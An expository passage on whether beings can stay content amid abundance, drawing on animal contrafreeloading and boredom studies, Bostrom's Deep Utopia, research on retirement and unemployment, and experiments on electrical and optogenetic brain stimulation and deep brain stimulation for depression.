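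### Working for food that is free

Experiments suggest that many captive animals like having something to do. In 1963 the psychologist Glen Jensen trained 200 rats to press a lever for food pellets, then also offered them a dish of the same pellets. Many rats kept pressing the lever for food even though the same food was free in the dish, a behavior researchers call contrafreeloading. Rats that had made more rewarded presses in training went on to earn a larger share of their food by pressing.

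Habit could explain Jensen's result, since some of his rats had made 1,280 rewarded presses. But *Free food or earned food?* (1997), Ian Inglis and colleagues' review of the later experiments, reports that untrained animals also work for food when free food is available. Animals work less for their food when they are hungrier and when the work is harder. They work most when the earned food comes with a moderate amount of change in what they see and hear.

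Inglis and colleagues explain contrafreeloading as a way of gathering information. Suppose a bird's usual patch gives 10 seeds a minute and another gives only 6. If the bird spends one minute in every ten at the poorer patch, it loses 4 seeds each time. But if the better patch fails one day and the bird has never tried the poorer one, it may search for half an hour and miss the 180 seeds it could have eaten there. With these invented figures, sampling saves more seeds than it loses if the better patch fails more than once every 450 minutes of feeding. Losing 4 seeds matters more to a hungry bird, which would explain why hunger reduces contrafreeloading.

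Gerbils behave as this theory predicts. According to *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens*, they prefer hard-to-reach food when it is hidden, but take the easy food when both kinds are in plain view and there is nothing to find out. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* (2020) describes another theory, that animals find it rewarding to control their surroundings. Both theories could be true. The goat study also notes that nobody has reported contrafreeloading in wild animals, so captivity may be part of the cause.

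An experiment on upbringing weakly supports the same conclusion. Coburn and Tarte (1976), in *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats*, raised eight rats in either bare or enriched surroundings for 39 days, then moved them for several weeks into chambers where they could eat free pellets or press a lever for food. The rats from bare surroundings soon learned to press and went on preferring to earn their food, while the others never learned. If boredom were the whole explanation, rats that had just lost their enriched surroundings should have been at least as keen on the lever. Perhaps early monotony makes any stimulation more rewarding later, but eight rats are too few to tell.

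If machines never failed to supply food, creatures would have no reason to keep checking other sources, and the urge to check might weaken over many generations. White Leghorn hens, which breeders have long fed and selected for laying, contrafreeload (work for food when the same food is freely available) less than red jungle fowl, the ancestors of domestic chickens.

### Animals that take the free food

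Cats are the best-known exception. In 1971 Koffer and Coulson gave six laboratory cats a choice between free food and food they could get by touching a switch, and all six ate the free food first. But the cats were below their normal weight, and hunger reduces contrafreeloading. Delgado, Han and Bain therefore tested 17 normally fed pets in their own homes for *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food* (2021). At each of ten feedings, they offered each cat equal amounts of its usual food on an open tray and in a puzzle that required it to scoop the food out with its paws. No cat ate more from the puzzle than from the tray, and eight ate less than a tenth of the food in the puzzle. Cats that were more active, as measured by collar trackers, were no keener on the puzzle than the others.

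In *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*, Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024) gave 38 dogs a tray of food and a fabric mat with food hidden in it. The dogs would search the mat while there was still food on the tray, but they did not prefer to start there. The researchers also surveyed earlier studies and found that almost every species tested, from giraffes to Siamese fighting fish, will do some work for food when free food is available. Whether animals prefer to work for it is much less certain. Five studies of rats found a preference and two did not, and for many species nobody has checked.

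Herbers (1981), in *Time resources and laziness in animals*, observed that many animals are idle for a surprising share of the time when they could be active. Delgado and colleagues cite research on free-roaming feral cats that spent almost 90 per cent of their time inactive and less than 1 per cent hunting. Herbers showed that an animal can get by if it works like a thermostat, starting to forage when hungry and stopping when full. According to *Sleep in Animals*, inactivity also saves energy and lowers the risk of injury or of meeting a predator. Selection can therefore favour animals whose feelings set *a* low once they have eaten.

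Such animals may still adjust what they count as enough. According to *When is it Worth Working?*, an online essay about experiments in which rats worked for water, animals consume somewhat more in times of plenty but also take time off.

Cats will leave a meal to catch more prey, so a cat that declines a food puzzle may still want to hunt and may not be content without it. Still, a well-fed cat with a warm place to sleep and something to chase now and then seems a good candidate for contentment in abundance. The fact that people bred cats to live with them is a weak objection, because lions also rest for most of the day and nobody bred them for it.

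### Mink with and without toys

Mink are less placid. Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, tested 29 mink on a research farm after seven months in one of two kinds of housing. Sixteen lived in plain wire cages with a nest box. The other thirteen had the same cages plus a tunnel to a much larger one with running water to wade in, shelves, and objects such as rubber dog toys, and they got something new every month. People fed both groups, so neither had to find food.

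An idle animal in a bare cage could be bored, apathetic or depressed, and Meagher and Mason needed a way to tell these states apart. They reasoned that an apathetic mink would take little interest in anything, and that one no longer able to feel pleasure would lose interest in rewards. They expected a bored mink to take more interest in everything, including things it disliked. To test this, they presented ten stimuli at the cages. Some were meant to be unpleasant, such as a puff of air, bobcat urine and the glove that handlers wore to catch the mink. Others had no obvious meaning to a mink, such as a maraca and a scented candle, and a moving toothbrush gave the mink something to chase.

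The mink from bare cages touched every type of object sooner. They also spent longer looking at and touching the objects, and this difference was clearest for the meaningless ones. They ate more treats but no more of their ordinary food, though the difference in treats was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. They showed as much fear as the other mink, so they were not simply bolder.

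In 2014 Timothy Wilson and colleagues left volunteers alone for fifteen minutes with nothing to do except think or press a button that gave them an electric shock. Twelve of 18 men and six of 24 women pressed it at least once, although all had said beforehand that they would pay to avoid the shock.

Later experiments partly confirmed the result for mink. *Boredom-like states in mink and their behavioural correlates* (Meagher, Campbell and Mason, 2017) again found more interest among mink in bare cages, this time with 20 males. For *Boredom-like exploratory responses in farmed mink reflect states that are rapidly reduced* (2021), Polanco, Meagher and Mason moved half of a group of 30 males from almost bare cages to enriched ones. About six days later, the moved mink spent less time in contact with the test objects, though they approached them no more slowly. This suggests that the interest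 reflected a passing state rather than a permanent change in temperament. In the earlier experiments, mink that lay awake a lot had seemed more bored, but the link disappeared when Polanco and colleagues pooled the data from all 79 animals.

Another possible explanation is that an enriched mink ignores a candle because it has a trough and toys at the other end of the tunnel, not because it feels any better. Even so, the comparison helps us judge abundance, because all the mink had free food and the ones with more to do were less eager for distractions of any kind. The bare cages resemble the pen of Universe 25, which also offered very little to do.

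*Freedom and Animal Welfare* points out that zoos, by protecting animals from hunger and predators, also take away the activities that would have filled their days. Many animals need something else to do, though some may be content to rest. Tasks get boring too, so having one is not always enough. Burn and colleagues describe a grey parrot named Alex, who named and counted objects perfectly in early sessions, then began to make errors and ask for water or to go back to his cage. In another experiment, rhesus macaques made consistent errors that seemed intended to get them a half-hour break.

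The evidence from captive animals comes from few species. *Towards a task to assess boredom-like states in pigs* (2024) notes that researchers long dismissed animal boredom as trivial and have only recently begun to study it. Their findings suggest that food and shelter without activity leave some animals bored, while cats and other animals that rest a lot may need only a little stimulation. Neither group needs to be in danger of going hungry to avoid boredom.

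### What machines would leave people to do

People, presumably unlike mink, can also ask what an activity is for. Bostrom notes that people do many things for the sake of a result. If a machine could produce the same result sooner and better, people would no longer have that reason to do the work themselves. In the post-instrumental world, exercise and study lose their purpose in this way. He extends the argument to shopping, since a program that knew a customer's tastes well enough would choose better than the customer. The argument would apply even to parts of raising a child, if robots were better at them.

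An activity still has a point when the desired result includes the person doing it themselves. Scott Alexander's 2024 review of *Deep Utopia* gives the example of religious fasting, since no robot can fast on someone's behalf. Similarly, if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do so. Practising the piano would also still have a point in a merely abundant society.

Lacking a purpose is different from feeling purposeless. A watchman who guards a vault every night, not knowing that thieves emptied it years ago, serves no purpose but may feel useful. A surgeon who saves a life every week can be depressed and think her work is pointless. Contentment depends only on the feeling, so a person can be content without settling the ethical question of whether an engineered purpose is worth having.

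Bostrom's answer to the loss of purpose comes in five layers. Each is for people who find the ones before it insufficient.

- **Hedonic valence** is pleasure itself. People with advanced technology could feel extremely good all the time.
- **Experience texture** is what the pleasure accompanies. They could take it in beautiful things or in great scientific truths, even if machines discovered the truths.
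- **Autotelic activity** is activity that people do for its own sake. They could be absorbed in dancing or conversation instead of merely looking on.
- **Artificial purpose** comes from goals that people adopt in order to have something to strive for. Climbing a mountain on foot is one, and AI systems could design others.
- **Sociocultural entanglement** covers purposes that come from other people and from traditions, such as honouring an ancestor or helping a team that the whole town supports.

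Bostrom says the pleasure in the first layer would depend on changes to the brain, which could remove boredom directly. The other layers could work, at least partly, for people with ordinary brains. If absorbing activities, games and shared traditions are enough to keep such people content in abundance, the middle reading of the claim is false for humans.

Alexander finds some of these purposes contrived. One person could promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climb would then make a real difference, but only because the promise was made to give it a purpose. He also doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift in two years, a contest would be decided by who missed the fewest sessions.

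People do not seem to mind much when machines outplay them. A computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and millions of people still play chess against each other. Alexander's weightlifters have a worse problem because they know the result in advance. Knowing that would require a nearly complete science of the body, and a society could have abundance without it. Most people who lift weights today also do so with no chance of winning anything.

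*Book review*, another online essay on *Deep Utopia*, treats Bostrom's brief remark that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose as a stronger argument than his main ones. If this is right, the wish for a purpose may be partly a habit of busy societies, and people who grew up without a purpose might not miss having one.

### Games, endless lives and cups of tea

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but she accepts a rule against this because without it there would be no golf. Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines do all the work and people have every good they could want, including love and knowledge. He concluded that playing games would be the only thing left to do. Someone who liked carpentry could build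 a house by hand although a better one was available at once, and someone who liked science could work out an answer without looking it up. Both would be playing a game, because they had chosen not to take the easy way.

Suits worried that people might discover they were only playing games and decide that such lives were not worth living. People who do crosswords know the answers will be in tomorrow's paper, but this rarely bothers them. They can take a goal seriously for an hour without believing it matters. But nobody has tested whether a person can live that way for eighty years with nothing else to work for.

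The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a long enough life would become tedious whatever it contained. "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who drinks an elixir at 42 and stays that age for three hundred years. By then everything bores her, and she refuses to drink it again and dies. Williams argued that her boredom was unavoidable. If her character stayed the same, everything that could happen to a person of that character would eventually have happened to her. If it changed enough to make new things interesting, it would be hard to see how the later life could satisfy the desires that had made her want to go on living.

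John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) by distinguishing pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that can be repeated. A man who climbs a mountain to prove that he can overcome his fear of heights has no reason to prove it again. People tire of repeatable pleasures, such as good meals, sex, music and prayer, if they have too much at once, but the appetite returns. Fischer saw no reason why a life with a good mixture of these should ever become boring.

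Fischer seems to be right about meals, since hunger keeps returning. Bostrom similarly suggests, in a passage Alexander quotes, that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on someone's 200th birthday, may be worth no less than one drunk a century earlier. But someone can enjoy every meal and still have long empty afternoons, so Fischer's reply works only if repeatable pleasures include activities that can fill that time, such as music or gardening.

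Williams was writing about endless lives. The woman in the abundant society may live for ninety years, and his argument gives no reason to think she would run out of interesting things to do in that time. It might give one if machines could also keep her alive indefinitely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued for novelty in a series of online essays on "fun theory" from 2008 and 2009. He thought that removing all the difficulty from a game does not improve it, and that a good future would offer better challenges instead of none. In his view, a challenge has to teach something to stay interesting, so puzzles of a familiar kind soon become boring. A mind of fixed size might eventually master everything it could learn, so he expected that people who lived very long would have to let their minds grow.

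A participant on the same forum formally asked in response that simple pleasures remain available too, including eating, dancing, laughing with friends, resting when tired and scratching an itch. One reply predicted that nobody with access to better things would keep wanting these for long. Another commenter said they had listened to a favourite song about 4,000 times in a row, but had also watched nearly every animated series worth watching and hardly enjoyed them any more.

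Fischer's distinction fits those two experiences better than either side of the forum dispute does. A story depends partly on the viewer not knowing what happens, but people can often enjoy a song they already know. Yudkowsky may be right about people who live for discovery, since they can't make the same discovery twice. But his argument doesn't show that everyone needs a steady supply of harder problems, and many people who garden, fish or play cards for fifty years don't seem to need one.

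### People who do not have to work

Some people already live without needing to work. Bostrom points out that a lack of work need not mean failure, since few people pity children or retired people for not having jobs. Research on retirement mostly supports him. Peter Eibich (2015) studied Germans around the ages at which they became eligible for a pension. This shows the effect of retiring better than comparing all retired people with all workers, because many people retire when they fall ill. Retirement improved the Germans' mental health and how healthy they felt. They slept and exercised more and were free of stress from their jobs.

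Unemployed people usually fare much worse, even when the state supports them. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it, and borrowing from the local library fell by about half. Jahoda later argued that, besides a wage, a job gives people a daily timetable, company outside the family, shared goals, a social position and something they have to do.

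The villagers were also very poor, since their benefits were small and ran out, so Marienthal shows little about abundance. In modern Germany benefits were more reliable. For "Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day" (2010), Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked unemployed and employed people there to go through the previous day and say how they had felt during each activity. The unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives, and they felt somewhat worse than employed people while doing the same things. But they could spend the working day on activities more pleasant than work, and the two groups felt about equally good on average over the whole day. Unemployment may therefore harm contentment less than surveys of life satisfaction suggest.

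Lost status probably explains much of the dissatisfaction among unemployed people. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) followed Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their days changed little, but their life satisfaction rose markedly once they could call themselves retired. People who retired from a job were as satisfied as before. Andrew Clark (2003) found in British data that unemployment hurt people less when more of those around them were also unemployed. In the abundant society nobody would have a job, so people would presumably feel no shame about being without one.

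Routine and company are harder to replace than status. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where people had very few opportunities to work. One group received a paid job for several weeks, another received the same amount of money without a job, and a third received neither. The job improved well-being considerably more than the money alone did. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay when the researchers offered them the chance.

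This is the closest human counterpart to the mink experiment, and it has the same limitation. A refugee camp, like a bare cage, offers very little else to do, so a job there may be valuable mainly because it fills an otherwise empty day. The study does not show that people with gardens, orchestras and football clubs would need a job. The refugees were also poor and had been through terrible violence, which may have made any distraction more welcome.

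Rich people have more choice in how to spend their time, and the survey of millionaires gave no sign that heirs are miserable. Paul Smeets and colleagues (2020) compared more than 800 Dutch millionaires with the general population. Both groups had about the same amount of leisure, but the millionaires spent more of it on active pursuits such as exercise and volunteering, and less on watching television or relaxing. People with more active leisure tended to be more satisfied with their lives, though this may be because satisfied people have more energy for it.

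Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield (2021) found in a survey of more than 20,000 Americans that well-being rose with free time up to about two hours a day, levelled off, and began to fall after about five. We can't tell from the survey whether the extra free time caused the fall. But in experiments, people who imagined having seven free hours every day expected to feel worse than those who imagined three and a half, mainly because they expected to feel unproductive. The difference disappeared when people imagined spending the time on hobbies or with others.

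None of these groups grew up in a society where nobody works. Retired people have had decades to make friends and acquire interests, and they may enjoy their leisure partly because they remember having to work. The woman would have no such memories, but she might also mind being unproductive less, since nobody would expect her to produce anything. She would probably not be bored for long if she had friends to see or a choir that needed her on Thursdays, but she might be if she had only learned to watch a screen.

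## Stimulating the brain's reward system directly

A wire in the right part of her brain might spare the woman the trouble of finding a choir. Direct stimulation is the limiting case of hedonic manipulation, because it supplies reward on demand. In the earlier formula, it adds a term *s* that does not depend on outcomes:

*F* = *b* + *k*(*x* − *r*) + *s*.

If she could keep *s* high for life, she would still feel good after her reference point *r* caught up with her circumstances *x*. Her neighbours' success and her empty afternoons would hardly matter. But feeling good is only the first half of the definition of contentment. Most of the problems with stimulation concern the second half, having no strong urge to change anything, which the formula does not include.

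### What the rats did

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect at McGill University. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds was giving a rat brief shocks to the brain in an open space when he noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one. He and Milner then gave rats a lever that switched on the current. Their 1954 paper reported the strongest effects in the septal area, deep in the forebrain. One rat pressed the lever an average of 742 times an hour when pressing delivered current, and hardly at all when it did not.

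*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviewed the experiments that followed. Each rat had a pedal that gave it a shock to the brain and nothing else. With the current off, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal was in front of the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or less after that. With the current on and the electrode at a rewarding site, it stepped on the pedal at least 200 times an hour. The rate depended heavily on the electrode's location.

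| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Preoptic area | up to about 3,000 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Anterior forebrain | as low as 200 |

The apparatus partly explains these high numbers. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more. At 5,000 presses an hour, it received current for less than 42 minutes of each hour.

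Stimulating most parts of the brain did not have this effect. In an early attempt to sample sites at random, Olds placed 76 electrodes in the midbrain and forebrain. Rats sought stimulation at 36 of them, avoided it at 11 and seemed indifferent at the other 29.

Olds wondered whether the current merely triggered a compulsive movement in a small box, so he tested rats in a maze with the pedal at the far end. Their first run of the day, before any stimulation that day, took more than 100 seconds on the first day and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three, so they evidently remembered the stimulation and went to get it. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid between two levers. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful foot shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food tolerated for a meal.

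The rats also varied in how long they kept pressing. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then carried on at the same rate. Rats with forebrain electrodes slowed down. One pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours. Olds took this to be genuine satiation. The forebrain results contradict Pearce's claim, in the original version of his essay, that stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres "never palls".

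Rats that want stimulation do not always want as much as they can get. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that both delivered stimulation. One also raised the current slightly for the next press, and the other lowered it. The two rats in their published figure switched between the levers and kept the current within fairly narrow bounds for hours. This looks like a satiable preference (one that a finite amount satisfies completely), at least for intensity. The rats may also have been cautious, because a stronger current spreads further and can reach neighbouring tissue where stimulation is unpleasant.

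### Whether they starve

Some rats neglect food when they can press a lever to stimulate their brains through an electrode, but only under particular conditions, whereas in popular accounts the rat presses until it starves to death.

In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy published the best-known demonstration that some rats will choose brain stimulation over food they need to survive. Their rats could press a lever for food for only about an hour a day. When a second lever offered brain stimulation during the same hour, some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of it pressing that lever that they would have starved. Rats with electrodes in the septal area kept eating.

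In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) compared brain stimulation with both water and food. They took 16 rats that would work for stimulation and gave each half an hour a day to press a lever for water while thirsty. For four days, a lever on the opposite wall also delivered brain stimulation. They later repeated the test with food. Eight rats almost entirely neglected both water and food, while the other eight kept pressing for both. Seven of the neglectful rats had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that passes through the hypothalamus. The eighth had its electrode in the ventral tegmental area, where that tract converges. None of the rats that kept pressing for water and food had an electrode in the bundle.

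Rossi and Stutz had also recorded when each rat stimulated itself. They later replayed the same pattern of stimulation regardless of what the rat did, with only the food or water lever working. The rats pressed for food and water about as much as they did without stimulation. This suggests that the current had not taken away their hunger or thirst, and that they had chosen it over food and water when they had only half an hour to divide between them.

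The playback made such a difference because the rat no longer had to give up other activities to get the stimulation. Suppose a meal is worth 20 units of reward and half an hour at the stimulation lever is worth 50. A rat that has time for only one of them chooses the lever. If the 50 units arrive anyway, eating brings a total of 70 and not eating brings 50, so the rat eats. Unconditional reward adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't change which one the rat chooses.

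Limited time also matters. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) let one rat stimulate itself whenever it liked for 20 days. The rat averaged 29.2 presses a minute day and night, or about 840,000 presses over the 20 days, and showed no sign of stopping when the researchers ended the test. A rat cannot live for 20 days without water, so it must have stopped to drink. At 5,000 presses an hour, its daily total would have taken about eight and a half hours, leaving plenty of time for meals and sleep.

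Starvation is therefore a poor objection to wireheading in an abundant society, where machines could bring food to the lever at any hour. A more serious objection, based on the playback experiment, is that stimulation may leave hunger and thirst as they were, so a creature could receive a great deal of reward and still have strong urges.

### What patients reported

People, unlike rats, can describe how stimulation feels. Most of the early human evidence comes from Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, reports that the work began in 1950, lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients. Heath's team first used stimulation on people with schizophrenia and later on people with many other conditions. The press and the profession mostly praised the programme for almost twenty years, until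 sharp public criticism began in the early 1970s. Many of the patients were severely ill and in Heath's care, so it is doubtful how freely they could refuse.

Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two men who carried devices with buttons that stimulated different parts of their brains. One had narcolepsy, which made him fall asleep without warning. The physiologist José Delgado recounts in *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* that the man pressed the septal button most. It relieved his sleepiness and made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it and often felt impatient and anxious. The other man had epilepsy. One of his buttons made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, and he pressed it repeatedly to try to retrieve it, even though the experience irritated him. Heath concluded that patients may stimulate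 themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

Heath's most notorious patient, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy who had been repeatedly hospitalized for suicidal depression. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, used stimulation to try to make him heterosexual, and arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* notes that the American Psychiatric Association then classed homosexuality as a "sexual deviation". This explains how the experiment could pass for treatment, but does not excuse it. Heath's biographer, Lone Frank, quoted in The New York Review of Books, sees him less as a monster than as "a gifted, curious scientist".

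B-19's case is also the best human evidence that stimulation can feel very good. Moan and Heath report pleasure, euphoria, relaxation and confidence, along with sexual arousal. In one three-hour session he pressed the button about 1,500 times, and he protested when they disconnected him. But the researchers who recorded his euphoria hoped to show that stimulation could change his sexuality, and he may have known what they wanted to hear.

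The most detailed account of compulsive use is *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986), which describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, but it also produced erotic sensations, though never orgasm. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more current. She sometimes begged to have her access limited, then soon demanded the stimulator back. Over two years she became anxious and almost completely inactive. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length.

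Portenoy and colleagues also found that while the current was on, her levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose, the left side of her body became weak and partly numb, and her verbal abilities got worse. These effects could have made her miserable regardless of what happened in her reward system. Her case shows that stimulation can become compulsive without bringing contentment, but a single case involving chronic pain and a badly placed current can't show that this always happens.

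Pearce writes that among humans, only depressed or deeply troubled people stimulate themselves compulsively. He may be right, but every patient in these reports was ill, and surgeons don't implant electrodes in healthy people to study self-stimulation.

### Wanting and liking

The patients' mixture of eagerness and frustration makes more sense if the brain has separate processes for being drawn to a reward and for enjoying it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls these "wanting" and "liking". In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues thought they were two sides of the same thing. They also shared the common view that dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, produced the pleasure of reward.

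In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) explain how experiments on taste changed their minds. Human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape at something bitter, and rats make similar faces, so the researchers could measure how much a rat liked a taste without making it work for anything. They expected drugs that block dopamine to reduce the rats' lip-licking for sugar, but the drugs made no difference.

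The researchers then destroyed all but 1 or 2 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or sought any other reward of their own accord. But when the researchers put a sweet solution directly into their mouths, the rats made the normal facial expressions of liking. They could even learn to dislike a sweet taste, which suggests that the expressions were not a mere reflex. In later experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly but did not make them seem to like it more.

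Berridge tested electrical stimulation itself with Elliot Valenstein, one of the two researchers behind the 20-day experiment. They reported in 1991 that current in the lateral hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly. But while the current was on, the rats' facial reactions to sugar showed no more liking than usual and, if anything, more disgust.

Evidence from humans supports the same conclusion. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine and leaves some patients apathetic, but Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which such patients gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said neither had any effect and that they were pressing both equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

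This distinction also explains why stimulating some rewarding sites made Olds's rats eat more, by almost 50 per cent in one case. If the current had felt like the satisfaction of a good meal, it should have made them eat less. A current that increased wanting would make them want both the food in front of them and the next press of the lever.

Heavy self-stimulation may be driven by a craving that each press of the lever renews. The craving grows while the pleasure stays the same or is absent, and a creature in that state is further from contentment than one that feels nothing. Pearce describes the rat at the lever as "urgently miserable" rather than blissful.

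That goes beyond the evidence. A rat's face shows how much it likes the taste in its mouth, and the current might produce a general good feeling that its face doesn't show. B-19 reported euphoria as well as urgency, although Berridge has suggested that even his case may have involved more wanting than liking. The safest conclusion is that the rate of pressing doesn't measure pleasure, so we can't infer from 7,000 presses an hour whether the rat was happy.

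### Whether electrical reward fades

Drug users often develop tolerance, needing larger doses to feel the same effect. Richard Solomon and John Corbit offered a general explanation in "An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation" (1974). They proposed that any strong feeling sets off an opposing process that pulls the creature back towards neutral. The opposing process starts more slowly than the original feeling and lasts longer, and repetition strengthens it.

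Suppose a drug produces 10 units of pleasure and triggers an opposing process that at first subtracts 2. The user feels 8 while the drug is active and −2 for a while after it wears off. After many doses, the drug still produces 10 units, but the opposing process now subtracts 9. The user feels 1 during the high and −9 afterwards, and takes the next dose mainly to escape the misery that earlier doses caused.

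George Koob and Michel Le Moal extended the idea in "Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis" (2001). They argued that a user who takes another dose before the opposing process has faded starts from a lower point each time, so baseline mood sinks. In the formula, the drug adds to *s* and slowly subtracts from *b*. If electrical reward did the same, the woman would need a stronger and stronger current just to feel as she had before the surgery.

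Serge Ahmed and colleagues (2002) used electrical brain stimulation to test how cocaine affects rats' sensitivity to reward. They measured the weakest stimulation that rats would work for. This threshold stays steady for weeks in rats that take no drugs, so the researchers could use it to track the effect of cocaine. They then let the rats take cocaine for either one or six hours a day. The rats with six hours took more and more cocaine, and their threshold rose day after day. The rats with one hour showed no such change.

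Electrical reward seems to fade much less than drug reward, at least with short sessions. One of Olds's rats responded to the same currents in the same way every day for eight months. But an hour of stimulation a day leaves 23 hours for any opposing process to subside, so this is a mild test. Valenstein and Beer's rat passed a harder test, but it was only one animal. These experiments also measured only how hard rats worked for the current, so the rats could have kept wanting it even as their pleasure faded.

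Robinson and Berridge think that wanting often grows because repeated, intermittent use of addictive drugs makes some people's dopamine systems more sensitive, a change that can last for years. They question whether withdrawal is the main problem in addiction, since people relapse long after it has ended and cocaine causes relatively little of it. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) restates the theory and adds that wanting can grow whether the pleasure stays the same or declines.

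Opponent processes and sensitisation could both operate in the same person. Which is stronger hardly matters for contentment, because opponent processes lower how the user feels between doses and sensitisation strengthens the urge for the next dose. Neither happens to everyone. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted and that fewer than 4 per cent of patients who receive opioids for pain develop a problem with them.

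### Light instead of current

Olds's electrodes excited all the neural tissue within about half a millimetre of the tip. Optogenetics is far more selective. Researchers insert a gene that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, then activate those neurons with light from an optical fibre. Mice readily learn to press a lever that activates their dopamine neurons this way.

Vincent Pascoli and colleagues (2018) let mice press a lever to stimulate neurons in their own brains, then added an electric shock to the foot. Only some of the mice kept pressing. In Rossi and Stutz's experiment, the position of the electrode could explain why some rats neglected their food, but here all the mice were stimulating the same kind of neuron. The compulsive mice differed from the others in the activity of a pathway from the frontal cortex to a region involved in habits and actions. Even a well-aimed stimulator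 might therefore make only some users compulsive.

Pearce, who has a stake in distinguishing his genetic proposal from electrode stimulation, writes that activating dopamine neurons with light reproduces wanting but not necessarily pleasure. This agrees with the experiments on taste, though lever-pressing is not direct evidence of how a mouse feels.

### Deep brain stimulation and the happier setting

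In modern deep brain stimulation, a device under the skin sends a steady stream of pulses to an electrode, and doctors choose the setting instead of giving patients a button as Heath did. Neurologists use it widely for Parkinson's disease, and psychiatrists have tried it on people whose depression had not responded to any other treatment.

Helen Mayberg and colleagues reported the first trial of deep brain stimulation for depression in 2005. They placed electrodes near a part of the frontal lobe that is overactive in depressed people. Four of the six patients were much better after six months, and some described a sudden calm in the operating theatre when the current came on. Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues (2008) instead stimulated the nucleus accumbens, a centre of the reward system, in three patients. Within minutes, one said he would like to visit Cologne Cathedral, and another wanted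 to take up bowling again. Neither reported a rush of pleasure. Depressed people often lack the interest in doing things that contented people often have, and the current seems to have restored it.

Larger trials were disappointing. Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) implanted devices near Mayberg's target in 90 patients and left the devices off in a third of the patients for six months. By then, 20 per cent of the patients receiving stimulation had responded, against 17 per cent of the others. After two years, about half of all patients had improved substantially, but by that point everyone was receiving stimulation and knew it. A Dutch trial by Isidoor Bergfeld and colleagues (2016) had better results. After a long period of adjusting the settings, patients did better with the current on than off, although only 10 of the 25 who began the treatment had responded.

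In 2025, researchers from Shanghai and Cambridge reported a trial in which 26 patients had electrodes implanted in the nucleus accumbens and a nearby region involved in anxiety. Half improved markedly, and about a third recovered almost completely. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from patients' expectations or the close attention they received. A larger trial by the device maker Abbott, with a sham-stimulation group, should better isolate the effect of the stimulation.

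These patients do not behave like the rats at the pedal. Pearce points out that, when the treatment works, they return to their jobs and families instead of seeking more stimulation. This is probably in part because they have no lever to press for more current, so like the rats in the playback experiment, they have no reason to neglect anything else. Their illness also complicates the comparison. Relief from severe depression brings a person closer to ordinary mood, and it is unknown whether the same current would lift a healthy person above it.

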